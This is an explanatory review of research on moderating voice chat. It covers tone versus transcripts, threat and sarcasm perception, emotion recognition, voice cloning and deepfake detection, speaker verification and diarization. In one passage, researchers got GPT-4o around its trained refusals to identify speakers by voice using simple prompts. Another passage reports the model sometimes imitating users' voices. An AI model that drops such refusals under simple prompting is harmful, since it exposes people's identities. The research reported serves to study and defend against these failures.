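Some researchers think the words account for most of what makes speech toxic. Liu, Nandwana and colleagues at Roblox write in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024) that classifying toxic speech "heavily relies on the semantic content of speech". They trained an audio classifier to represent each clip similarly to how a text model represents its transcript. On English clips from real voice chat, this raised average precision, a measure close to PR-AUC, from 58.2 to 62.8 out of 100 across four categories. The score for racist speech rose most, from 66.3 to 77.3.

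As with Roblox's other voice classifiers, the training labels came from a text filter. But people labeled the test clips, so the gain is good evidence that a better grasp of meaning helps. Profanity scored about 95, while bullying reached only 41 even after the improvement. Tone might help with detecting bullying, and so might knowing what the players had said to each other beforehand, but Liu and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

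Experiments at Meta gave similar results. For *MuTox* (2024), Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues built a dataset covering 30 languages and asked annotators whether the harm came from particular words or from an aggressive tone, a raised voice or a veiled threat. They trained a classifier that could take either audio or a transcript. When trained on all the languages, it did better on average with transcripts. *Seamless* (2023), an earlier paper on speech translation, reported that transcripts gave over 8% higher recall at the same precision.

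The experiments show that replacing a transcript with audio can make moderation worse if the audio model captures the meaning of the words less well. They don't show that the voice adds nothing to the words. The classifier's audio input passed through SONAR, an encoder designed to represent the meaning of a sentence, which may have discarded much of the tone. Text classifiers had also picked out the likely toxic clips in advance.

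### Prevalence in real voice chat

Two studies measure how often software flags players in real games, but neither separates harmful words from harmful delivery. Both use ToxMod, a moderation tool that analyzes emotion and volume as well as a transcript. Kowert and Woodwell's *Moderation challenges in digital gaming spaces* (2022) studied 11,462 players of games from three small studios. ToxMod flagged 26.4% of them at least once in 30 days. Woodwell works for Modulate, which sells ToxMod.

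Three categories made up 99% of the 25,291 offenses: racial or cultural hate speech, sexual vulgarity, and hate speech about gender or sexuality. The definitions of all three refer mainly to what people say. Only about 260 offenses fell into any other category, including violent speech and "audio assault", which means drowning out a conversation with noise. This small number is only weak evidence that wordless abuse is rare, because ToxMod gave each offense one main category and the count excludes abuse that ToxMod missed. The study also doesn't show how often tone determined whether ToxMod flagged someone's words. Kowert and Woodwell report that game companies acted on 99% of the severe offenses that ToxMod flagged, which is evidence of high precision but doesn't measure recall.

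The rate was far lower in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) covers a month of data from late 2023. The data has 207 million records, each for one player in one match. ToxMod flagged 0.037% of them, or about one in 2,700. Even if every flag had fallen on a different player, less than 1% of the 8.8 million players in the data would have been flagged.

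Much of the gap between 26% and 1% may come from how the researchers counted. Morrier and colleagues had only a sample of matches, ToxMod covered only English at the time, and their records may include many players who never spoke. Kowert and Woodwell chose equal numbers of adult-sounding and child-sounding players, although ToxMod flagged the adult-sounding players about twice as often. Because flag rates depend so much on the game and the method, a figure for speech that is harmful only in its delivery on one platform might not apply to another.

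To estimate how much harmful speech is missed when only the words are read, researchers would need people to judge a random sample of real voice chat twice, once from the transcript and once from the recording, without a text classifier choosing the clips. The sample would have to be large. If 0.5% of clips broke a rule, and 5% of those did so only through their delivery, 100,000 clips would contain about 25 examples. A large platform could label that many clips. For TikTok's comparison, at least three people labeled each of more than 160,000 items.

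## When does tone change whether speech is harmful?

Tone matters most when the words are ambiguous. "I know where you live" might come from a friend offering a lift or from someone making a threat, whereas a racial slur breaks most platforms' rules in any tone. Experiments show that listeners find the same sentence more threatening in some deliveries than in others, and that the sound of a sentence reveals far more about sarcasm and emotion than its text does. There is less evidence that using tone improves moderation. In a Microsoft test on gaming chat, emotion recognition barely improved an audio classifier. Listeners also disagree widely about how threatening a given voice sounds.

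### How voices convey emotion

Listeners judge a speaker's feelings from pitch, loudness, speaking rate, timing and voice quality together. Pitch depends mainly on how fast the vocal folds vibrate (the fundamental frequency, measured in hertz, or Hz). Timing includes pauses and drawn-out syllables. Voice quality is whether a voice sounds breathy, creaky, strained or shaky.

Angry people often speak louder, higher and faster. A sarcastic speaker may slow down, flatten their pitch or stretch a word ("you're sooo smart"), and a contemptuous speaker may sigh or sound bored. A distressed speaker's voice may shake, or their speech may become slow and flat, with long pauses.

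These are only tendencies, and the same cue can mean several things. *Acoustic Correlates of the Voice Qualifiers* (2020), a survey of the research, describes a confident voice as having more energy, higher pitch, a faster rate and fewer, shorter pauses than a doubtful one. An excited player calling out instructions and a furious player could both fit that description.

Menace is even harder to define. University of York researchers compared recordings from criminal cases with threats acted out by volunteers and found no consistent vocal strategy. Some speakers raised their volume, pitch or tempo, while others lowered them. Tompkinson, in *Spoken Threats from Production to Perception*, a book on forensic linguistics, endorses a warning against equating angry speech with threatening speech, because people can threaten someone without being angry. A detector for shouting would miss quiet threats.

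### Mild words that threaten or humiliate

Many threats don't mention harm. *Ratings of 'threat' and 'intent' by listeners exposed to neutrally-worded utterances* (Watt, Kelly and Llamas) gives the example "It'd be a shame if something were to happen to your kids". Linguists call this an indirect threat, because the words alone could also be a warning or an expression of concern.

Tompkinson describes an English trial from 2012 that centered on such a remark. A man in a police cell told a custody officer, "I will do summat about it when I get out" ("summat" is northern English for "something"), and added that it wouldn't be with guns. Prosecutors treated this as a repeat of an earlier threat to kill. The officer supported that reading by citing the man's aggressive tone, his behavior and the circumstances.

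Experiments can isolate the effect of tone. In one by Tompkinson, 40 listeners heard "I know where you live" and "I wouldn't do that if I were you". A single speaker recorded both sentences in two accents, and software shifted the average pitch to 90, 115 or 140 Hz. Listeners rated the same words as most threatening at the lowest pitch and least threatening at the highest. They also found a London Cockney accent more threatening than a standard southern English one, so the voice can also mislead listeners. Both effects were stronger for "I wouldn't do that if I were you", the less threatening sentence overall.

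*Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues* (Tompkinson, Mileva and Watt, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners perceived more threat in "I know where you live" when the speaker had tried to make it sound threatening than when the speaker had tried to make it sound harmless.

These experiments show that delivery can change how people interpret a sentence, but they don't measure how often moderators would need to hear the delivery. In Tompkinson's collection of real spoken threats, only 29% were indirect, so a good text classifier could catch many of the others. It would have to look for more than swearing, since only 37% of the threats contained any profanity. The true share of indirect threats may be higher, because Tompkinson gathered the recordings from public sources online, where direct threats are probably easier to find.

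Mild words can also humiliate. If a player with a stammer is trying to explain a plan and a teammate says "take your time", the remark may be kind or cruel depending on whether it comes with a patient pause or a loud sigh. ToxicTone, the Mandarin dataset, has a label for a dismissive or impatient tone.

### Sarcastic praise

Luo and colleagues give "You are so smart, you are a genius" as an example of sarcasm that mocks its target. If four teammates said this to a player who had just lost them a match, it would be bullying, but a text classifier would probably rate each message as friendly.

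Sarcasm doesn't always depend on the voice. Yadavalli and colleagues point out that anyone can recognize the sarcasm in "Wow, the dog smells amazing after rolling around in the garbage!" from the words and some knowledge of dogs. But a reader can't tell whether "I really love this place!" is sincere without more information.

Detecting sarcasm isn't enough to detect bullying, because most sarcasm is harmless. People use it to complain about the weather or make fun of themselves. For this reason, *Towards Probing Speech-Specific Risks in Large Multimodal Models* (2024), which classifies how delivery can make low-risk words harmful, lists only "malicious" sarcasm under hostility. To apply that distinction, a system has to work out whom the speaker is mocking and whether the target minds, and the tone of one sentence may not be enough to determine either.

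### A voice that contradicts "I'm fine"

Someone might tell a voice assistant "I'm fine, I just can't sleep" while crying. The transcript describes insomnia, but a person who heard the recording would probably ask what was wrong. The risk is to the speaker, so the sensible response is to check on them or offer support rather than block the message.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for threats or sarcasm. ToxiAlert-Bench can't be used to test whether software notices a crisis that the speaker denies, because every toxic clip in its mental health category contains harmful words.

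Crying is also much easier to interpret than a flat voice. A monotone might come from despair, tiredness, boredom or a cheap headset, and some people always speak that way. An assistant meeting someone for the first time can't notice a change in their voice the way a listener who knows them can. But a false alarm does little harm if the assistant only asks an unnecessary question, so an operator could reasonably act on weaker evidence here than it would before suspending an account.

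### Rough words between friends

Tone can also show that hostile words are harmless. Luo and colleagues list "shut up" and "you suck" as examples of bullying, but friends often say both to each other while laughing.

Friendly speech doesn't always sound friendly. Two friends yelling insults over a close match may be loud, fast and high-pitched, so a text filter and an anger detector could both flag them. *Aggression in Hindi and English Speech* (2022) deals with a similar problem by labeling aggression and threat separately. One label covers openly aggressive speech that is very unlikely to lead to conflict or violence, such as a heated television debate, and another covers speech that isn't openly aggressive but could still lead to violence. A platform that treated anger as a sign of harm would wrongly flag the first kind and miss the second.

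### Measuring tone in bits

Yadavalli and colleagues, who found that audio conveys roughly ten times as much as text about sarcasm and emotion, also measured how much each conveys about whether a sentence is a question. They started from the identity

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where Y is the correct label and X is either the audio or the text. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone hears or reads the sentence, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The first term comes from counting labels. If half the sentences are sarcastic, H(Y) is 1 bit.

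To estimate the second term, Yadavalli and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from X, ran it on test sentences and averaged −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.8 leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty, and a guess at 0.5 leaves 1 bit. For the text, they used versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For the audio, they used the part of the speech recognizer Whisper that encodes sound, and another speech model, wav2vec 2.0.

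Billa calls the audio figure minus the text figure the acoustic surplus. Yadavalli and colleagues attribute all of it to prosody, arguing that the rest of the audio, such as accent and background noise, is mostly irrelevant to the label.

The sarcasm data came from MUStARD, a set of 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. The other sentences came from MSP-Podcast, a set of podcast speech labeled with ten emotions. For the question task, Yadavalli and colleagues removed punctuation from the transcripts so that question marks couldn't reveal the answer. The last column of the table shows the differences they report. The values in the audio and text columns are approximate, calculated from those differences and the ratios in the paper.

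| What the listener wants to know | Audio (bits) | Text (bits) | Difference, attributed to prosody (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it sarcastic? | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Which of ten emotions does it express? | 0.5 | 0.05 or less | 0.46 |
| Is it a question? | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Text did best on questions because English usually marks them with word order ("are you coming?") or a question word. Even for questions, the audio conveyed 2.4 times as much information as the text.

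The sarcasm figures look small because they are fractions of a single bit. If a classifier were equally confident about every line, the 0.22 bits from audio would correspond to being right about 77% of the time and the 0.02 bits from text to about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Audio is therefore much more informative than text, but it still leaves most of the uncertainty about sarcasm. It also removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about emotion.

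The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. An imperfect classifier overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so each figure for audio or text is likely to be too low, but the difference between them could be too high or too low. Yadavalli and colleagues acknowledge that larger text models might extract more from the words, which would shrink the gap. They also chose their best models by performance on the test data, which tends to inflate the results, especially with only 690 lines. If any audience laughter remained in the comedy clips, the method would have counted it as prosody.

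The data also differ from ordinary conversation, because comedy actors exaggerate and real people are sarcastic much less than half the time. None of the three labels measures harm, so the result can't be used to estimate how many violations were missed.

### Does the rest of the conversation reveal the tone?

All of these figures are for single sentences, but moderators can often read more than that. If the transcript shows that a player has just driven the team's only vehicle into a lake, a moderator can tell that "you are a genius" is sarcastic without hearing it. A transcript of the whole exchange should therefore lose less than a transcript of one line.

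*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use context to understand one another, to argue that the same phrase can be harmless or deeply offensive depending on tone, power relations and what people said before. Power relations and earlier remarks can appear in a transcript, at least in part. In the English trial, the alleged threat, "I will do summat about it", supposedly repeated an earlier one. Nobody had recorded the earlier threat, but a transcript that included it would have made the later words much easier to interpret.

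Yadavalli and colleagues also expect longer context to help text more than audio. They cite an earlier finding that the preceding lines improve sarcasm detection in MUStARD, and other work suggesting that most of what prosody adds comes from the sentence itself. If both are right, the tenfold gap would narrow with longer excerpts, but they didn't test this, so it isn't clear by how much.

The same doubt applies to most comparisons of audio with transcripts. The clips in ToxicTone last 2 to 10 seconds, so when Luo and colleagues found that adding emotion features helped, they were comparing against an isolated transcript. The benefit might be smaller in a system that had the last five minutes of conversation. TikTok's transcript version had contextual metadata and still did clearly worse than audio on sexual content, but metadata isn't the same as the earlier conversation.

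Context can also arrive too late. A friend's reply of "haha, you wish" suggests that a threat was a joke, but a filter that has to decide before delivering the message can't use the reply. The reply may also be misleading, since people who feel intimidated sometimes laugh along.

Earlier conversation can even be misleading. Suppose a group of friends has traded mock death threats all evening, and then one of them loses his temper and means it. In the transcript, his threat looks like the previous twenty, and the change in his voice may be the only sign that he is serious. In *What the /fᴧk/?*, an analysis of a scene from the television drama *The Wire*, Gold and McIntyre argue that theories of implied meaning have generally paid too little attention to how people sound.

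Researchers could settle much of this by asking people to judge the same remarks as text and as audio, both alone and within the whole exchange. For moderation, the important comparison is between the text and the audio of the whole exchange.

### Does recognizing emotion improve moderation?

If tone often decides whether speech is harmful, software that recognizes emotion should help moderators. Lin and Emmanouilidou (2022), in *Toxic Speech and Speech Emotions*, tested this at Microsoft on 630,000 voice clips from an online gaming platform, each at most 15 seconds long. The clips came from speech reported as breaking the company's rules, and an expert on those rules judged about one in six toxic.

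Their basic classifier received only the audio, without a transcript, as a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. They first trained one network to recognize both toxicity and emotion. This made moderation worse, and recall on toxic clips fell from 47% to 38%. The network seemed to learn separate patterns for the two collections of recordings instead of something useful to both tasks. The overall score fell further when they added a training step that forced the network to treat the collections alike.

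They then trained the emotion model separately and combined its output with the moderation model's, which let them compare three kinds of emotional information. The first was arousal and valence, meaning how worked up a speaker sounds and how pleasant the feeling is. The second was sentiment (negative, neutral or positive), learned from either one or five public collections of emotional speech. The third was the speaker's attitude, learned from 110,000 clips of customer support calls.

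| Emotional information added | Weighted F1 | Precision on toxic clips | Recall on toxic clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.385 | 0.473 |
| Arousal and valence | 0.771 | 0.384 | 0.457 |
| Sentiment, one collection | 0.776 | 0.393 | 0.453 |
| Sentiment, five collections | 0.773 | 0.391 | 0.467 |
| Attitude | 0.769 | 0.384 | 0.474 |

Sentiment helped most, but only slightly. In 1,000 clips with the same share of toxic speech, the version trained on one collection would raise about nine fewer false alarms than the basic classifier but miss about three more toxic clips. Lin and Emmanouilidou don't report confidence intervals, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

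The researchers suggest that emotion recognition added little because nearly everyone in the data sounded unhappy. When they labeled 300 random clips by hand, most of the sentiment was negative. A negative tone can't separate toxic clips from harmless ones if both have it. Much of the public emotion data also came from actors in controlled settings, who may not sound much like players on cheap microphones. Emotion recognition might be more useful on all of a platform's voice chat than on clips that someone has already reported.

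The basic classifier already received the audio, so the small gain also doesn't mean that tone is unimportant. Lin and Emmanouilidou measured what a separate emotion model adds to a system that can use pitch and loudness, not what audio adds to a transcript. ToxicTone allows both comparisons. Emotion features raised the F1 of Luo and colleagues' transcript classifier from 57.5 to 62.5 out of 100, but adding the same features to those of a general speech model changed F1 from 60.9 to 60.6. The general model's features presumably already contained most of the useful information from the emotion model.

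Emotion features alone did worse than the transcript, with an F1 of 48.0. The best result, 64.2, came from combining the transcript, general speech features and emotion features. Emotion recognition may therefore be worth adding for an operator that uses only transcripts, but an operator that already classifies the audio directly may gain little from it.

### Listeners disagree about tone

A single person labeled each clip in the Microsoft data, which matters because people interpret the same voice differently. Tompkinson and colleagues asked 12 speakers to record simulated calls about a bomb at York railway station, then had 85 listeners rate how threatening each recording sounded, from 0 to 100. To estimate how much a jury might disagree, they repeatedly drew random groups of 12 listeners and measured the gap between the highest and lowest rating in each group. The average gap ranged from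 58 points for the utterance with the most agreement to 77 for the one with the least.

Those gaps depend on the two most extreme people in each group, so they exaggerate the typical disagreement. But the middle half of the ratings for an utterance still spanned more than 27 points on average. The disagreement remained after Tompkinson and colleagues adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others. Ratings of the speaker's intent to harm varied in much the same way.

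The listeners did tend to find voices more threatening when they perceived them as low-pitched, though this was clear only for male speakers. The pitch measured by software had no significant effect, so a moderation system couldn't reproduce the listeners' judgments by measuring pitch. The causation may also run partly the other way, since someone who finds a voice menacing might remember it as deeper.

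In a second experiment, Tompkinson and colleagues paired the recordings with photographs of faces and asked people to rate only the voice. People rated male voices as more threatening when the face looked dominant. A moderator watching a live stream may therefore judge a voice differently from one who only hears it.

Agreement is higher for some other judgments. The two experts who labeled ToxiAlert-Bench reached a kappa of 0.82, although their labels covered harmful words as well as delivery. That result can't be compared directly with the ratings of ambiguous voices, because the experts sorted clips into categories while the listeners used a 100-point scale, which leaves far more room to differ.

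Disagreement among listeners limits how well any tone detector can work. If half of listeners hear a threat and half don't, many will disagree with a classifier trained on one person's label, however well it processes the sound. A platform could ask several people to label each clip, train the classifier to predict what share of them would object, and act automatically only where nearly everyone agrees. Luo and colleagues had at least four people label each ToxicTone clip and used the majority view. They plan to release the individual labels, which would let other researchers check whether people disagree more about tone than about words.

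## Which harms depend on whose voice it is?

Whether speech is harmful can depend on whose voice it is, such as when someone impersonates another person, when one of the speakers is a child, or when a banned user returns under a new account. Voice identity can also determine who is responsible for abuse in a group call. Even an accurate transcript may leave out this information about the speaker. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it could detect one narrow version of the problem, an assistant that stops using its assigned voice. Cloned voices on social media are much harder to detect. In one study, listeners mistook clones for the real person about 80% of the time, and in another, eleven academic detectors did little better than guessing.

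### The same words from a cloned voice

Suppose a parent gets the voice message "I've lost my phone, can you send the rent to this account?" It is an ordinary request if their daughter sent it, but fraud if a stranger sent it using a clone of her voice. A text classifier would give both messages the same score because the words are identical.

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), a magician made the audio for $150, using a service that offers cloning for as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million. A text filter might have caught this call, because telling people not to vote could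 break a platform's election rules whoever says it.

The words were less useful for judging harm in a case from Iraqi Kurdistan. Less than two weeks before the October 2024 parliamentary elections, a media outlet posted audio on Facebook of what sounded like two politicians discussing how to rig the vote. If the recording was genuine, it was evidence of corruption that people had good reason to share, but if someone had faked it, it was an attempt to mislead voters.

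The case reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale*, the post drew about 200,000 views. Two users reported it, and Meta closed both reports without review. When one of them appealed, Meta upheld its decision because of a classifier score. Meta labeled some other posts with the same audio as possibly altered, after consulting a news outlet and a partner organization. In its ruling, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, the Board required Meta to label this post too and told the company to invest in technology that identifies manipulated audio at scale.

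The case is good evidence that what a platform should do with a recording can depend on whether the voices are real, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy. The Board calls the clip only "likely manipulated", and people with outside knowledge seem to have done more to identify it than software did. Once Meta had labeled one copy, software that only matched copies of the audio could have labeled the rest.

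Meta's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025) describes a cruder imitation, a Facebook video in which an AI version of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário's voice claimed that a game was easy to play and could pay better than working as a teacher or bus driver. A text classifier might have flagged this as a likely scam, but it couldn't have detected that the endorsement was false. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough* reports that people flagged the ad more than 50 times and that it drew over 600,000 views. The Board found that Meta hadn't authorized its frontline reviewers to enforce its rule against this kind of celebrity impersonation, so better voice analysis wouldn't have helped much unless those reviewers could act on the results.

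### How software compares voices

Speaker verification tests whether a recording matches a particular person's voice. The operator starts with a reference recording of that person. A neural network turns it into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the voice and, ideally, ignores the words. The network has learned from many speakers to give similar vectors to clips of the same person and different vectors to clips of different people. The software then turns the new recording into a vector and compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

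s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u is the reference vector and v is the new one. The result runs from −1 to 1, and the software accepts the speaker if s is above a set threshold.

Barrington and colleagues used this kind of comparison, with vectors of 192 numbers, to match each of 220 speakers with the most similar-sounding other person. Those pairs had an average similarity of 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably accept many of them as the same person. A threshold of 0.9 would separate more of them, but it might reject a genuine speaker who had a cold or a new microphone. Engineers often summarize this trade-off as the equal error rate. They set the threshold so that the software accepts the same share of impostors as it rejects of genuine speakers, and report that share, which is 0% for a perfect system and 50% for guessing.

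Synthetic-voice detection tests whether software generated the recording, whoever it sounds like. It relies on traces that speech generators leave in the sound, so it doesn't need a reference recording. The two tests can give different results for the same clip.

| Recording | Does it match the claimed person's voice? | Did software generate the voice? |
|---|---|---|
| The person speaking | Yes | No |
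| A good clone, used for fraud | Probably | Yes |
| A good clone, used with the person's consent | Probably | Yes |
| A human impressionist | Possibly | No |
| A stock AI voice | No | Yes |

A clone can pass verification because its maker designed it to resemble the person, and an impressionist can pass synthetic-voice detection because the voice is human. Neither test can separate a fraudulent clone from a legitimate one. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, point out that people who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their own voice. A platform that banned every synthetic voice would block them too, so it also needs to know whether the person agreed to the clone.

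### An assistant that slips into the user's voice

While testing GPT-4o, its 2024 voice assistant, OpenAI saw rare instances of the model unintentionally imitating the user's voice. An assistant with this fault might start explaining a recipe in its usual voice and finish in the user's, and a transcript wouldn't show the change.

OpenAI allowed the model to use only a few preset voices, made with voice actors, and trained it on examples in those voices. It also built a classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it. If the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. OpenAI doesn't explain how the classifier works, but the task is essentially speaker verification with the preset voice as the reference.

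OpenAI reports that its classifier had a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, with a recall of 1.0 in both. It therefore caught every deviation that OpenAI considered meaningful, and about 4% of its English flags were wrong. The test material included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings.

These are OpenAI's internal figures, and it doesn't give the number of test clips or define a "meaningful" deviation. The precision also depends on how common deviations were in the test. If half of the test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 would mean a false alarm in about 4% of the conversations without one. At that rate, if one real conversation in 10,000 contained a deviation, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by about 400 to one. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may disconnect more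 conversations than necessary outside English, which it treats as a problem of product quality. Falsely accusing a user of impersonation would be worse than the annoyance of a needless disconnection.

OpenAI's task was also easier than a social platform's, because OpenAI had clean audio straight from the model and knew which voice should be in it. A platform usually has compressed recordings of people and no reference samples of their voices.

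OpenAI published much less about voice imitation when it launched GPT-Live in 2026. Its launch document lists voice cloning and impersonation among the areas that testers found "policy-compliant by default", which suggests that the model behaved acceptably before OpenAI made any specific fixes. The document gives no figures for either and doesn't mention a classifier that compares the output with a preset voice. OpenAI may still be using the classifier, since the document is short and omits many details. But manual testing is a weak way to rule out a fault that was already rare in GPT-4o.

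OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and reports that the model correctly refused 98% of the time, up from 83% in an early version. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, got around these refusals with simple prompts and asked the model to name 12 public figures from recordings. After they removed the clips in which it could name the speaker from the transcript alone, its accuracy on the clips it answered ranged from 11.5% for the poet Ocean Vuong to 100% for Donald Trump.

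This is direct evidence that a recording can reveal who is speaking when its transcript doesn't. It doesn't show that such a model could catch impersonators. He and colleagues didn't test clones, and the model would presumably also answer "Trump" if it heard a good clone of Trump's voice.

### How well people recognize clones

A human moderator who listens to a suspicious clip may still be unable to tell whether it is genuine. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 native English speakers in the United States, using two short recordings of each person. They then ran two experiments with 604 listeners in total.

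In the first, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the figure was only 11%, so listeners weren't just saying yes to every pair.

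In the second experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones. Judging single clips is closer to a moderator's task, since a moderator rarely has a genuine recording for comparison.

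Lavan and colleagues found even less difference. Their 50 listeners labeled clones as human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, which mixed in other AI voices, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had cut breaths, hesitations and background noise from both the real and cloned clips, which may have removed clues that listeners normally use.

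Both studies used short clips of strangers, so they can't show how well a mother would recognize a clone of her daughter's voice. She might notice mistakes that a stranger would miss, but if she is worried, she may not listen as closely as the participants did. Barrington and colleagues also found that people did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, which is sensible advice for a phone call, but a moderator reviewing a ten-second recording can't question the speaker.

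Both studies also used commercial cloning tools from 2024 or earlier. Newer clones are probably harder to recognize.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Synthetic-voice detectors that do very well on laboratory recordings often fail on fakes that have circulated online. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven detectors on 24,529 clips of 180 public figures, collected from seven platforms and in 14 languages. About a quarter of the clips were fake. Nine of the detectors had equal error rates below 8% on an older laboratory dataset, but all eleven had rates between 40% and 50% on the new clips. One detector's rate rose from 0.15% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing at random.

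Li and colleagues think compression by the platforms and unfamiliar speech generators both contributed. Better training data helped somewhat. When they trained one type of detector on eight different datasets, the best version had an error rate of 27.65% on the new clips.

The researchers labeled a clip as fake if the video included a statement that the audio was AI-generated, or if the words were clearly out of character for the speaker. They checked the out-of-character clips against verified speeches and other reliable sources. A reader who knew enough about the speaker might have caught some of these fakes from a transcript. Fakes with plausible words, which platforms most need a detector to catch, are probably underrepresented.

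Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, using recordings that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real clip. Three open-source detectors that had scored at least 0.99 on their original test data scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on these recordings. The best commercial detector did far better, with a recall of 84% and a precision of 89%.

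The result for commercial detectors is probably too favorable, because some of the labels depended on such detectors. When Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of being fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. They adopted this rule because a skilled impressionist can be impossible to tell from a clone. For example, the comedian Jordan Peele used his own voice for a well-known imitation of Barack Obama.

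The open-source detectors improved a lot after training on some of the 2024 recordings, but their accuracy dropped by about 18% on clips with background music, and they missed more of the fakes. Anyone who makes a fake can add music to it, and Chandra and colleagues report that this is common.

Other tests also favor commercial detectors. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own detector, cites two public comparisons in which proprietary systems far outperform open models trained on an older laboratory dataset. But where fakes are rare, even a good detector could flag more real clips than fake ones. If 1% of clips were fake, a detector with an equal error rate of 10% would raise about eleven false alarms for each fake it caught. An operator could reasonably use it to choose clips to investigate, but not to remove them automatically.

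*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that most detectors are designed for complete files, whereas calls and voice assistants deliver sound a little at a time. A detector that needs the whole file could check the daughter's voice message before the parent received it, but it couldn't interrupt a live caller who was using her voice.

### Children's voices

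A child's voice matters because the same words can call for a different response when one of the speakers is a child. "Want to come over and watch a film?" may be harmless between adults, but it's alarming when an adult stranger says it to a nine-year-old. An AI companion that can discuss sex with an adult shouldn't do so with a child. If the child gives only short answers, a transcript may contain no clue to their age, while their voice makes it obvious.

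Estimating a speaker's age is harder than verifying their identity, because no reference recording can be used to confirm it. Voices change gradually, so a seventeen-year-old may sound much like a nineteen-year-old, and some adults sound young. An adult who wants to befriend children can also use a voice changer to sound like a child. The age on the account is useful and doesn't require voice analysis, but a child can enter a false birthday or borrow a parent's phone.

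Synthetic voices need a different rule, based on how old they sound, because they have no actual age. An operator might permit a sexual line in an adult voice, but the same line in a childlike voice could amount to a sexual portrayal of a child. A check like OpenAI's would stop an assistant from drifting into a childlike voice, since the voice wouldn't match the preset, but it wouldn't help with a product that lets users design their own voices.

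There is little public evidence about how well companies handle these harms. OpenAI, for example, reports no separate result for the childlike voices its testers tried with GPT-Live.

### Who said it in a group call

In a group call, it may be clear that the words break the rules but unclear who said them. If a transcript assigns "I'm going to find out where you live" to the person who received the threat, the platform might ban the victim and leave the other person free to continue. Word error rate doesn't measure this mistake because it counts only errors in the words, so a transcript can score a perfect 0% with every line under the wrong name.

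The risk depends on how the sound reaches the platform. If each player's microphone arrives as a separate stream, the platform knows which account the words came from, but not whether someone else was using the headset. If several people share a microphone, or the platform has only a mixed recording, software has to separate the speakers by their voices, which is called speaker diarization. A common method cuts the recording into short segments, turns each one into a vector, as in speaker verification, and groups similar vectors under labels such as "Speaker 1".

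A one-word interjection gives the software little audio for identifying the speaker, and two similar voices can end up under one label. When people talk over each other, they are harder to tell apart, and the transcript gets more words wrong. Some transcripts don't separate the speakers at all, so an argument between two people could read like one person's rant. He et al. list the presence of several speakers among the information that transcription can lose.

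Acting quickly increases the risk of attributing speech to the wrong speaker. In OpenAI's current system, a check that ran before a message was final could hold a user responsible for something said by the assistant or someone else in the room.

### Banned users who return

A banned user who opens a new account and says "Hi, can I join?" breaks the rules just by being there, but a text classifier could not detect that from the words. The platform may recognize the person's device or payment card, and the voice could provide another clue. The platform could store a vector representing each banned user's voice and compare the voice on every new account with those vectors.

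Searching a whole list produces far more mistakes than verifying one claimed identity. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match, and the list has N voices, then the chance that an innocent newcomer matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

assuming that the comparisons are independent. With a false-match rate of 0.1% and 1,000 banned users, the chance is about 63%. A match might justify a closer look at the account, but not an automatic ban. Keeping the vectors would also bring the platform under laws on voiceprints in some places.

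A returning user can also disguise their voice. *Voicemod launches Key Pocket, bringing voice changing to phones and consoles* (Popa, 2026) describes a device that changes voices live on phones and consoles, where this had been difficult. Its maker says that 5.7 million people use its software every month. Most of them presumably want to amuse their friends, so a platform that treated every altered voice as an attempt to evade a ban would wrongly punish many people.

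Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a form that software can read. Where the marks survive, a platform could recognize an artificial voice without judging how it sounds. But Barrington and colleagues expect scammers to move to tools that don't add marks, and a mark showing that a voice is artificial doesn't show who is using it.

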